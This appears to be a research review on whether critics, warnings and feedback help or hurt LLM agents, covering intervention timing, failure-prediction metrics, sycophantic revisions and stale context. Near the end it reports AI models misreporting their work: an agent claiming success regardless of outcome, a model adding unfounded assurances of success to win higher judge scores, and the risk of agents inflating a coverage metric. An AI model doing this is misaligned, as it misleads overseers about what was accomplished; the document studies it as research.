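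No variant raised accuracy on HotpotQA or GAIA. Even with the best variant, MiniMax's accuracy fell 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, from warnings with uncalibrated probabilities. Vasudev and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.014 for this gain. If they haven't already corrected for testing four variants, a standard correction would raise the p-value to 0.056.

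A high failure rate is not enough to make intervention worthwhile. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA questions without intervention, and every variant of the intervention made its results worse.

MiniMax collapsed partly because many of its runs never finished. On HotpotQA, 46.1% of its runs ended without an answer with intervention, compared with 3.3% without it. When an intervention undid an action, the agent tried something else, which often triggered another intervention, and it ran out of steps before answering.

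Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of the difference between GLM and MiniMax to calibration, which reduced interventions by 71% for GLM but only 3% for MiniMax. But without calibration, the two models were interrupted about equally often (2.5 and 2.8 times per task), and GLM still lost at most 3 points on HotpotQA while MiniMax lost at least 26. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from how the models respond to interruptions.

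### Interrupting a correct answer

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly right away. One HotpotQA question asked which Cantonese slang term for Westerners can also mean "ghost man". Without the critic, Qwen answered "Gweilo" at once. With the critic, three interventions made the agent less confident, and five steps later it gave the term in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong.

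Intervening at that point in a run can do little good. The agent has the right answer and is about to submit it, so at best it will ignore the warning. The critic also has little to judge beyond the question and an answer with no research behind it.

The critic also intervened far too often, even though its AUROC for Qwen was 0.98. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs with Qwen, it intervened three or more times in 78 runs, but the agent failed only 42 of the questions when it ran without interventions. The critic must therefore have intervened three or more times on at least 36 of the 58 questions that the agent would have answered correctly on its own.

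These interruptions increase cost as well as reduce accuracy. In all six examples that Vasudev and colleagues describe in detail, including two recoveries, the run with intervention took two to 18 more steps than the run without it. They don't report total token use.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend waiting at least two steps before intervening, but on ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit. When interventions were allowed only late in the run, Qwen's success rate was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% when the harness undid actions, compared with 5.8% without intervention. An ALFWorld task takes several actions, so an early intervention can't spoil a correct first answer, and an early mistake uses up part of a short budget. A coding agent is in a similar position in its first two steps, since it can hardly have a finished patch by then.

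Waiting a little may still be wise where agents can correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so warnings may become less necessary as models improve. But some recoveries took dozens of steps, and the researchers didn't test any interventions, so we don't know whether a warning would have been quicker.

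### Timing, wording and the size of the critic

Several further tests with Qwen on HotpotQA help separate the effect of the critic's judgment from the effect of interrupting the agent. All rows below use undone actions.

| When the harness intervened | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| Critic's estimate above 60% | 51.0% |
| Critic's estimate above 70% | 54.0% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
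| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

More frequent random interruptions did more harm, and the critic's timing was only slightly better than random timing at the same rate. The advantage was 2 points in this comparison, or about 6 if the critic's score is the 54.7% from the main experiment. Allowing interventions only after step 5 worked about as well as the best critic. If all the harm had come from the first two steps, that rule should have restored the full 57%. It fell 4 points short, so either later interruptions also did some harm or the gap is due to chance.

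Removing the text of the warning had small and inconsistent effects. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, while GLM's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. A warning without its text leaves the action in place and adds nothing, so the run should be the same as one without a critic. Yet with the text removed, Qwen still scored 5 points below its baseline without a critic. Unless the software changed something else, chance alone can produce differences of that size in these tests.

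Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the standard warning with one written by the agent's own model. Qwen's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the baseline, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for these messages begins with "STOP" and gives a predicted probability of failure, but it has no place for details of the mistake. The test may therefore be better evidence about forceful warnings than about informative ones.

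Larger critics, with 14 billion parameters, were no better, reaching an AUROC of at most 0.93, probably because the training data covered only 158 tasks.

### Difficult tasks and failing runs

A high AUROC may also come from knowing which tasks are hard, rather than from recognizing a run that is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two tasks from the Django software project ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate (10% or 90%), without looking at the runs, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. But it cannot tell which attempts at a given task will fail, because it gives them all the same score.

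Most AUROC figures mix runs from many tasks. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.9% of the comparisons used to calculate AUROC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used the first five turns scored 0.54 on comparisons between attempts by the same model at the same task. That rose to 0.65 after 20 turns, but it stayed at 0.50 in another set of 67,074 runs with a stronger model.

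They also calculated that stopping runs early increases the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only if the predictor's AUROC within a task is at least roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above what early predictors achieved. A warning might require less accuracy than stopping a run, because the agent can ignore it.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test Vasudev and colleagues' critic, so it is unclear how much of its 0.94 comes from recognizing hard questions. A critic that mostly recognizes hard questions could still help decide which tasks to give to a stronger model, but it would be much less useful for deciding when to interrupt an agent.

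An agent's own confidence has a similar weakness. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models stated their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the end of a run predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure tested, including confidence, exceeded 0.60. Agents changed direction often, an average of 8.5 times per run on BrowseComp, so low confidence in a search they were about to abandon did little to predict whether the final answer would be right. Confidence halfway through was more informative on coding tasks, where earlier edits constrain later ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

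### Choosing between finished runs

Even a perfect critic would have had limited value in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment. They estimated the effect of a critic that undid actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, which makes the disruption rate zero and the gain p·r. They compared this with running the agent twice without interruption and having a perfect judge pick the better answer. The last two columns are calculated from their HotpotQA figures.

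| Model | No intervention | Perfect critic | Better of two runs | Failures recovered by intervention | Failures recovered by a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 11% | 31% |

Intervening with the perfect critic gained 4 to 8 points, while taking the better of two runs gained 7 to 11. For all three models, starting again recovered more failures than intervening did.

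The same figures show how much results vary without any intervention. For Qwen, a second ordinary run solved 11 questions in 100 that the first did not. If both runs were about equally accurate, the first also solved about 11 that the second did not. A comparison of two ordinary runs would therefore show about 11 "recoveries" and 11 "disruptions". The HotpotQA comparison with intervention had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so chance variation could account for most of Qwen's result, though not for MiniMax's loss of 26 points.

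For Qwen, running the agent twice and choosing the better answer would raise the cost per correct answer by 68%, even with a free and perfect judge. Running the agent again only after a failure would reach the same accuracy and raise the cost per correct answer by 20%, but the harness would need a way to identify wrong answers.

Real judges are much less reliable. When one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to expect the full gain.

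An agent's confidence at the end of a task may be a better guide than its confidence along the way. Li and colleagues compared an agent that paused to reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80% with one that finished, then started again if its final confidence was below 90%. When the second agent restarted, it was told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It was more accurate than the first agent for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three research benchmarks.

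In coding, the harness can also choose among versions of a patch from the same run. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes five runs in which an agent wrote a patch identical to the accepted fix and later destroyed it. Saving each version made all five patches recoverable. A method that chose among saved versions without access to the accepted fix raised GPT-5's success rate by 3.0 points, but the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

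### Corrections that say what is wrong

Vasudev and colleagues describe their two interventions as deliberately simple, and their warning contained no information about the mistake. *RIPPLE* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents, directly tested how much such information matters by continuing runs from identical points with the same remaining budget and changing only the text of a critique. A critique that named the cause and suggested a direction raised recovery over the next eight turns by 23.1 points compared with no critique, while a generic one of the same length and style raised it by 2.2. Delivering the critique late lowered recovery by 16.9 points, which is another argument against always waiting.

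A harness can also check an action for likely errors before running it. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a proposed action with patterns from earlier runs and predicts the type of error, such as a repeated action or one whose precondition isn't met. The agent then proposes another action. For example, an agent about to put a plate on the countertop without first cleaning the plate can correct its plan before anything in the simulation changes.

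Zheng and colleagues report that the share of tasks completed rose by an average of 14.7% across four simulated environments, including ALFWorld. They used three modest models: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B. The detector labeled 62–93% of actions correctly, depending on the environment and model.

Accurate diagnosis may not fully explain the gains. Language models that rarely identified the right error still often improved the agents' results when used as detectors, perhaps because their comments were useful anyway or because any prompt to reconsider helped. The study didn't include a placebo message to distinguish these possibilities. The gains were smaller in one environment, a text game, where the system raised the completion rate from 62.5% to 65.0% with Qwen and from 70.0% to 75.0% with Gemma. Each rejected action also requires another model call, and the main results don't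 account for these extra calls.

In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent proposes several possible actions at each step, and a guide model chooses one to run without sending the agent any messages. The guide judges each proposal against criteria written for the specific bug, such as which files are likely to matter. The table shows results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

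| Model size | Method | Solved | Minutes per task | Commands run per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | One ordinary run | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| | Several full runs, one chosen | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| | Guide model | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30 billion | One ordinary run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| | Several full runs, one chosen | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| | Guide model | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

With the larger model, the guide raised accuracy by 7.7 points and increased the time taken by 63%. It was only 1.3 points, or about six tasks, more accurate than choosing among full runs, but it took a little over half as long. This is the best evidence that help during a run can compete with selection afterwards. The guide never interrupts the agent or tells it that it has gone wrong, so the agent has no warning to misinterpret. However, the guide must be trained on a large set of software tasks,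 and Han and colleagues don't give token costs for the three methods.

For stronger agents, the most favorable result comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues. Their system had the agent generate its step again when uncertainty was high. In tests on real software bugs with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, this raised success by up to 15.6 points, but the agents took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long, depending on the model.

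Other evidence on uncertainty is less encouraging. *When Uncertainty Isn’t Enough* tested similar triggers on code that models wrote in a single response. Regenerating uncertain code lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations, mostly by 3 to 10 points, while regenerating code after a verification step raised it by 6 to 26 points. Stated confidence is also a problem with strong models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were overconfident about their success on coding tasks.

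Newer models show the same contrast between specific and unspecific feedback. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave progressively more help to agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 96 comparisons, showing the agents their execution errors and allowing retries left median token use unchanged and never lowered the score by 5 points or more. Adding a round of revision with no information about the outcome doubled token use and raised the score by at least 5 points in only seven comparisons.

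Execution errors don't count as signals here, but they show what information a warning has to supply when no error appears. With Qwen3.5-9B on multi-step search questions, retries fixed 24% of the failures that had produced a visible error and 1.5% of those that hadn't. A critic would be most valuable for failures without an error, but it would have to identify the mistake itself.

### Trying an intervention on 50 tasks

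Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers run a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching an intervention on, because its effect depends so much on the agent, the tasks and the kind of help. The steps below follow their procedure, with an added check for chance variation (step 3) and an added cost comparison (step 6).

1. Choose 50 tasks like the ones the agent will face, and fix the model, instructions, limits and intervention.
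2. Run every task without the intervention and with it.
3. Run every task a second time without the intervention, and count how many outcomes change anyway.
4. Count the recoveries and disruptions, and calculate p, r and d.
5. Switch the intervention on only if p is clearly above d/(r + d).
6. Compare the cost per success, including the cost of the critic.

In the pilot, p is above the break-even rate exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, so the developer can just compare the two counts. The rates help predict what would happen on tasks with a different failure rate, but only if r and d stay the same.

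On ALFWorld, r and d don't seem to have stayed the same between the pilot and the full experiment. In the full experiment, Qwen's failure rate without intervention was 94%, not 89%. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points from undoing actions, but the actual gain was 1 to 2 points.

With so few tasks, r and d are very uncertain. Treating the 150 ALFWorld runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 7–19% for r and 33–77% for d. The break-even rate could therefore be as low as 0.64 or as high as 0.91, a range that includes the observed failure rate of 0.89. If the intervention had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions would occur about 23% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same task tend to resemble each other.

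Running each task only once would estimate d less precisely. With an 11% success rate, 50 runs would contain about five successes. If the intervention turned three of them into failures, the estimate of d would be 60%, with an interval from 23% to 88%.

A pilot of this size can still prevent serious damage, because a loss like MiniMax's would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. But an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points would require about 1,450 pairs of runs, if outcomes changed as often as in the ALFWorld pilot.

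A developer who can save and copy a run partway through can learn more from the same number of tasks. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) copies the run at the point where the harness might intervene, then continues one copy with the intervention and one without. Both copies have the same history, so earlier differences can't affect the comparison, and the developer pays for the shared part only once.

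Promising pilot results also need to be retested on new runs. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested simple rules for restarting coding agents in 194 model runs. An initial gain from cutting runs off did not recur in a second test.

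## When the feedback itself is wrong

Any signal that depends on a judgment will sometimes be wrong. A critic can predict failure for a run that is going well, and a coverage estimate can leave out a file the fix needs. The harm depends on how readily the agent abandons correct work, which several experiments have measured by criticizing correct answers.

### Criticism of correct work

In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had five language models answer questions, read one critique and answer again. Some critiques only asserted that the answer looked wrong. Others cited studies that didn't exist, or quoted real web pages that supported a different answer. The researchers told the models to assess each critique and revise only if it was justified.

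On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% after criticism without evidence and to 54.6% after criticism with invented evidence. o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, started at about 98% and stayed at 93% or higher in both cases. Accuracy fell the most when the criticism used real web pages, by more than 50% for most models. But that test used only questions for which a web search had repeatedly found support for another answer, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

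Newer models resist mistaken criticism better. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models. A simulated user criticized correct work, usually with a brief objection that named no specific fault. The table lists the models from oldest to newest and shows how often each then gave up a correct verdict on a code patch, a correct report or a correct answer to a hard exam question.

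| Model | Verdicts on a patch | Reports | Exam answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 93% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 9% | 0% | 8% |

There were only 15 correct reports per model, but the exam answers show the same trend. In the patch reviews, an objection lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether their verdict was right or wrong.

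Mistaken criticism also wastes work. When the models wrote code over several turns, they edited files after 56–80% of mistaken complaints. They broke a requirement the code had already met after only 0–21% of these complaints, depending on the model and the test, but unnecessary edits still add turns and tokens.

### Counting repairs and losses

Criticism can also lead a model to fix a wrong answer. By the break-even formula from the previous section, a critic that objects to every answer helps only when the model's failure rate is above d/(r + d).

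The table applies this formula to three experiments in which models were told their answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The results for the small models come from *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), and those for the chemistry model come from *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). GPT-4o's disruption rate is calculated from Ming and colleagues' figures for bare criticism.

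| Model | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science questions | 63% | 24% | 27% |
| Two small models | 12.5–14% | 42–43% | 75–77% |
| Chemistry model | about 6% | 22–32% | 79–84% |

GPT-4o had a low break-even rate, but it initially failed only 3.5% of the science questions, so it had far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The chemistry model failed 58–71% of its questions, which was still below its break-even rate. Negative feedback lowered its accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points compared with a neutral request to review the answer.

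The same threshold applies to a critic that objects only some of the time. If r and d stay the same, the share of its objections that are justified must exceed d/(r + d). A critic advising one of the two small models would have to be right about more than three-quarters of its objections.

A model can also abandon a correct answer when it reviews its own work. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-27B review its answers to 18 questions about spatial relations in images, once on its own and once with cropped images, in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*

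| Review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 1 | 2 | −1/18, or −5.6 points |
| With cropped images | 2 | 4 | −2/18, or −11.1 points |

Both reviews changed a correct "back" to "left" on a question about which side of a girl faced a car. The review with cropped images made twice as many repairs but lost twice as much, so counting only the repairs would be misleading.

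The model answered 48% of the study's full set of spatial questions correctly. If it started with nine right answers out of 18, self-review had a recovery rate of 1/9 and a disruption rate of 2/9, while the other review had rates of 2/9 and 4/9. Both reviews have a break-even failure rate of 67%, above the assumed 50%. But so few answers changed that chance could easily explain both losses.

Constant negative feedback isn't always harmful. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and o4-mini improved more on math problems when the feedback always said "incorrect" than when it always said "correct". The paper attributes this to the models rechecking their work after negative feedback. Rechecking may be especially useful in math, because a model can often verify a solution by working through it again.

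### Misleading information or none

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) compared misleading information with no information. Agents answered HotpotQA questions by searching a small collection of Wikipedia pages, with at most eight steps. The searches returned accurate results, irrelevant paragraphs or no evidence, while the instructions and tools stayed the same. These are ordinary tool results, not signals, but few studies of signals include this comparison. Scores are F1 out of 100, based on the words an answer shares with the correct one.

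| Model | No evidence | Irrelevant results | Accurate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 0.1 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 2.8 | 65.8 |

All three models did worse with irrelevant results than with none. Pages on the right topic that lacked the answer were almost as harmful, with a score of 9.5 for Qwen.

Belief in false information may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the results were irrelevant, so it may often have run out of steps before answering. An agent can answer from memory when it is clear that it has no evidence, but it has a reason to keep searching while it keeps receiving text.

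A single bad result did much less damage. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, close to its score when every search was accurate. This suggests that an occasional false signal does less harm than one that is wrong in the same way on every turn, such as a coverage estimate that always leaves out the same file.

### Correct feedback that models do not use

Models that accept bad advice can also fail to use good advice. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each failed attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the error without revealing the answer.

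Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. Each model's target was the accuracy it would reach if it used all the feedback it received. After ten attempts, the best models were still 15–25% below their target on AIME, a math competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers attributed 63–100% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors, depending on the benchmark and model version, to its failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest came from poor feedback, even though the critic knew the answer.

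Explanations still helped far more than telling the model only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with explanations and 47% without them. On multiple-choice questions, models could have found the answer by elimination, but they often repeated a choice after being told it was wrong. Discarding answers the model had already tried raised accuracy, though not to the target. The experiment retried only wrong answers, so it couldn't measure how often the same feedback would lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

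Later studies also find that models don't make full use of feedback, and that some use it much better than others. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two models revised faulty responses with and without a user's feedback. On natural conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. The research agents that Sabharwal and colleagues tested left most of the gaps in their reports unfilled after one round of feedback.

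The form of the feedback can matter as much as its accuracy. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text games. After a rejected action, feedback that gave the error's location, the value found there and the allowed alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 points over the raw error message. The location and value alone added little. A message such as "You have not found all the relevant code" may also be correct without helping an agent decide what to do.

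In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed to water a plant with a simulated robot, then succeeded on its next attempt after receiving a critique that the nozzle faced away from the plant. A second attempt without the critique failed. With only one attempt of each kind, the example only illustrates that a current model can use a correct critique.

A successful revision doesn't prove that the model used the feedback. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with a particular misconception. Stronger models usually corrected their answers even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, apparently by solving the problem again. Without this placebo, the corrections would have looked like an effect of the feedback.

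### True signals that mislead

Even a true signal can do harm. Earlier sections described previews that may prompt early answers, context limits that may lead an agent to finish too soon, and warnings that interrupt a good run. A true signal can also mislead when it is out of date or covers only part of the task, or when the agent pursues the number the signal displays.

A status line that was true on turn 10 may be out of date by turn 20 but still be in the agent's input. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Changes* that even frontier reasoning models sometimes answer with an old value when the new one is also in the input. In open models, they could often recover the new value from the model's internal activity when its answer was wrong, so the model had the information but did not use it.

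*STALE* (2026) describes an assistant with long-term memory that could recognize that its user had moved from Seattle to Austin. But when a question assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, the assistant began its answer with advice about Seattle. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes a similar error, in which agents make false claims about a file because someone has changed it since they read it. The paper's system, Concord, detects the change and then updates, labels or hides the old text.

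Appending each new status line preserves the cache discount, but it leaves the old values in place, and the agent can confuse them with the current one. Ledger's replaceable status view keeps the discount without leaving old values behind.

Feedback can be accurate but cover only part of the task. Huang and colleagues recorded 65 robot episodes in which the agent's code produced an error. In 62 of them, the agent later ran code without an error, but it completed the whole task in only three. The lack of errors was accurate feedback about the code but little evidence of whether the robot had moved the right object.

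*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports a similar problem with business software. The software rejected badly formed requests but accepted poor decisions and violations of company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was correct.

Sabharwal and colleagues' experiment is a weaker example. Their feedback covered facts, analysis and citations but left out presentation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved on all three, but its presentation score fell from 60.4 to 56.1. That score also fell to 57.1 after the control message, so most of the decline probably came from rewriting the report.

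An agent that receives a coverage figure could try to raise the figure for its own sake, opening every file in the project to reach 100% without getting closer to a fix. This risk is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tests it directly. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* interprets its agent as aiming for code that runs instead of a correct result, but the agent may not have known that the result was wrong.

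*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a different kind of system, a model that simulates tool results. The model earned higher scores from a judge by adding assurances of success, without becoming more accurate. This does not establish that showing an agent its score causes such behavior. In the ContextCov experiment, by contrast, agents that received messages about broken project rules followed more of the rules and also solved slightly more tasks.

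### Safeguards

Zhang and colleagues told agents that tool results might be unreliable, but this improved scores only modestly. Agents also often expressed doubt about misleading results and followed them anyway. Ming and colleagues explicitly allowed models to reject a critique, but that evidently wasn't enough for GPT-4o. Neither study told the model how often the source had been right, and doing so might work better.

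Filtering out bad information doesn't always improve performance. Zhang and colleagues tested a check that accepted a result only if repeated searches agreed. With Qwen, when most results were misleading, the check rejected nearly all the bad ones, but the improvement in performance was limited. With Llama, the check made performance worse. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, so removing a result left it with little to rely on.

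Ming and colleagues found that real sources made misleading criticism more persuasive, which suggests that citations alone are a poor safeguard. Evidence is more useful when the agent can test it. For example, a coding agent can run a failing test from a critic, but it can't easily verify a quotation that supports the wrong answer.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) argues that a small critic should offer general strategy and leave specific actions to the stronger coding agent, because detailed instructions might replace the agent's good reasoning with worse reasoning. The paper gives this as a reason for its design, not as the result of a comparison. Ray and Goyal's results favor specific instructions when the source of the feedback knows exactly which actions are possible.

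Simply telling a model to stand firm also makes it reject valid feedback. Bui tried increasingly forceful instructions on exam questions and found that they protected right answers only by making the models reject valid hints as well. With similar instructions during unfinished coding work, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports.

Bui instead has the agent record its main claims before it reads the feedback, along with the evidence for each claim and its confidence from 0 to 1. If the user then objects without naming a fault and the agent's confidence is at least 0.5, the agent keeps the work and asks what failed. If the user names a fault, the agent checks it. The table shows the results for 75 correct reports that received mistaken criticism and 25 flawed ones that received valid criticism, across all five models.

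| Method | Correct reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

The timing accounts for most of the gain, since the record and the rules were otherwise the same. At these rates, recording claims first would help more than it hurt if at least 9% of the criticism was mistaken, although the estimate of harm rests on a single unfixed report. Gemini 4.0 Argon did not benefit here, spoiling no correct reports without the record and one with it.

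The record adds a model call on every turn and can make smaller models commit to an unfinished draft. Bui therefore also tested a version for coding that writes the record only when the agent's overall confidence is below 0.9. This version used 85% fewer tokens on records, and with it Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74% of real user-reported bugs, compared with 52% without any record. An agent can still copy a user's earlier mistake into a later record as an established fact.

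*Enabling Timely Guidance Before Skill Retrieval* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives agents short "warm tips" drawn from earlier tasks, such as a reminder to check a command's parameters. The system drops tips that have a bad record. The tips are general advice rather than signals about the current run, but the same selection method could work for signals too.

After each task, a language model reads the outcome and a list of the agent's tool calls, then labels each tip helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Helpful labels raise a tip's score, and the other two lower it. On later tasks, a fixed rule picks the highest-scoring tips that match the task's subject, so selection needs no further model calls.

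Liang and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3.6-27B on 23 coding tasks, running each task three times. The last column averages the success rate over every turn limit from 1 to 60, so it rises when agents finish sooner.

| Version | Solved within 60 turns | Average over all turn limits |
|---|---|---|
| No tips | 82.3% | 45.6% |
| Tips without usefulness scores | 82.6% | 45.4% |
| Tips with usefulness scores | 84.1% | 53.3% |

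Without the scores, the tips had essentially no effect. With them, the final success rate rose negligibly, by about one run in 69. Agents finished nearly five turns sooner on average, counting unsolved runs as 60 turns, but this gain is uncertain because results without the scores varied widely between repetitions. Successful runs took 31% less time than without tips on these tasks but 8% more on a set of mobile-app tasks. The system had no consistent advantage in token cost.

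The scoring method could also discard good tips. It counts any tip that the system doesn't show during a task as irrelevant, which lowers the tip's score and makes it less likely to appear next time. The labels are based on one model's assessment of what helped. A developer could get better evidence by withholding each tip on a random share of tasks and comparing the results.
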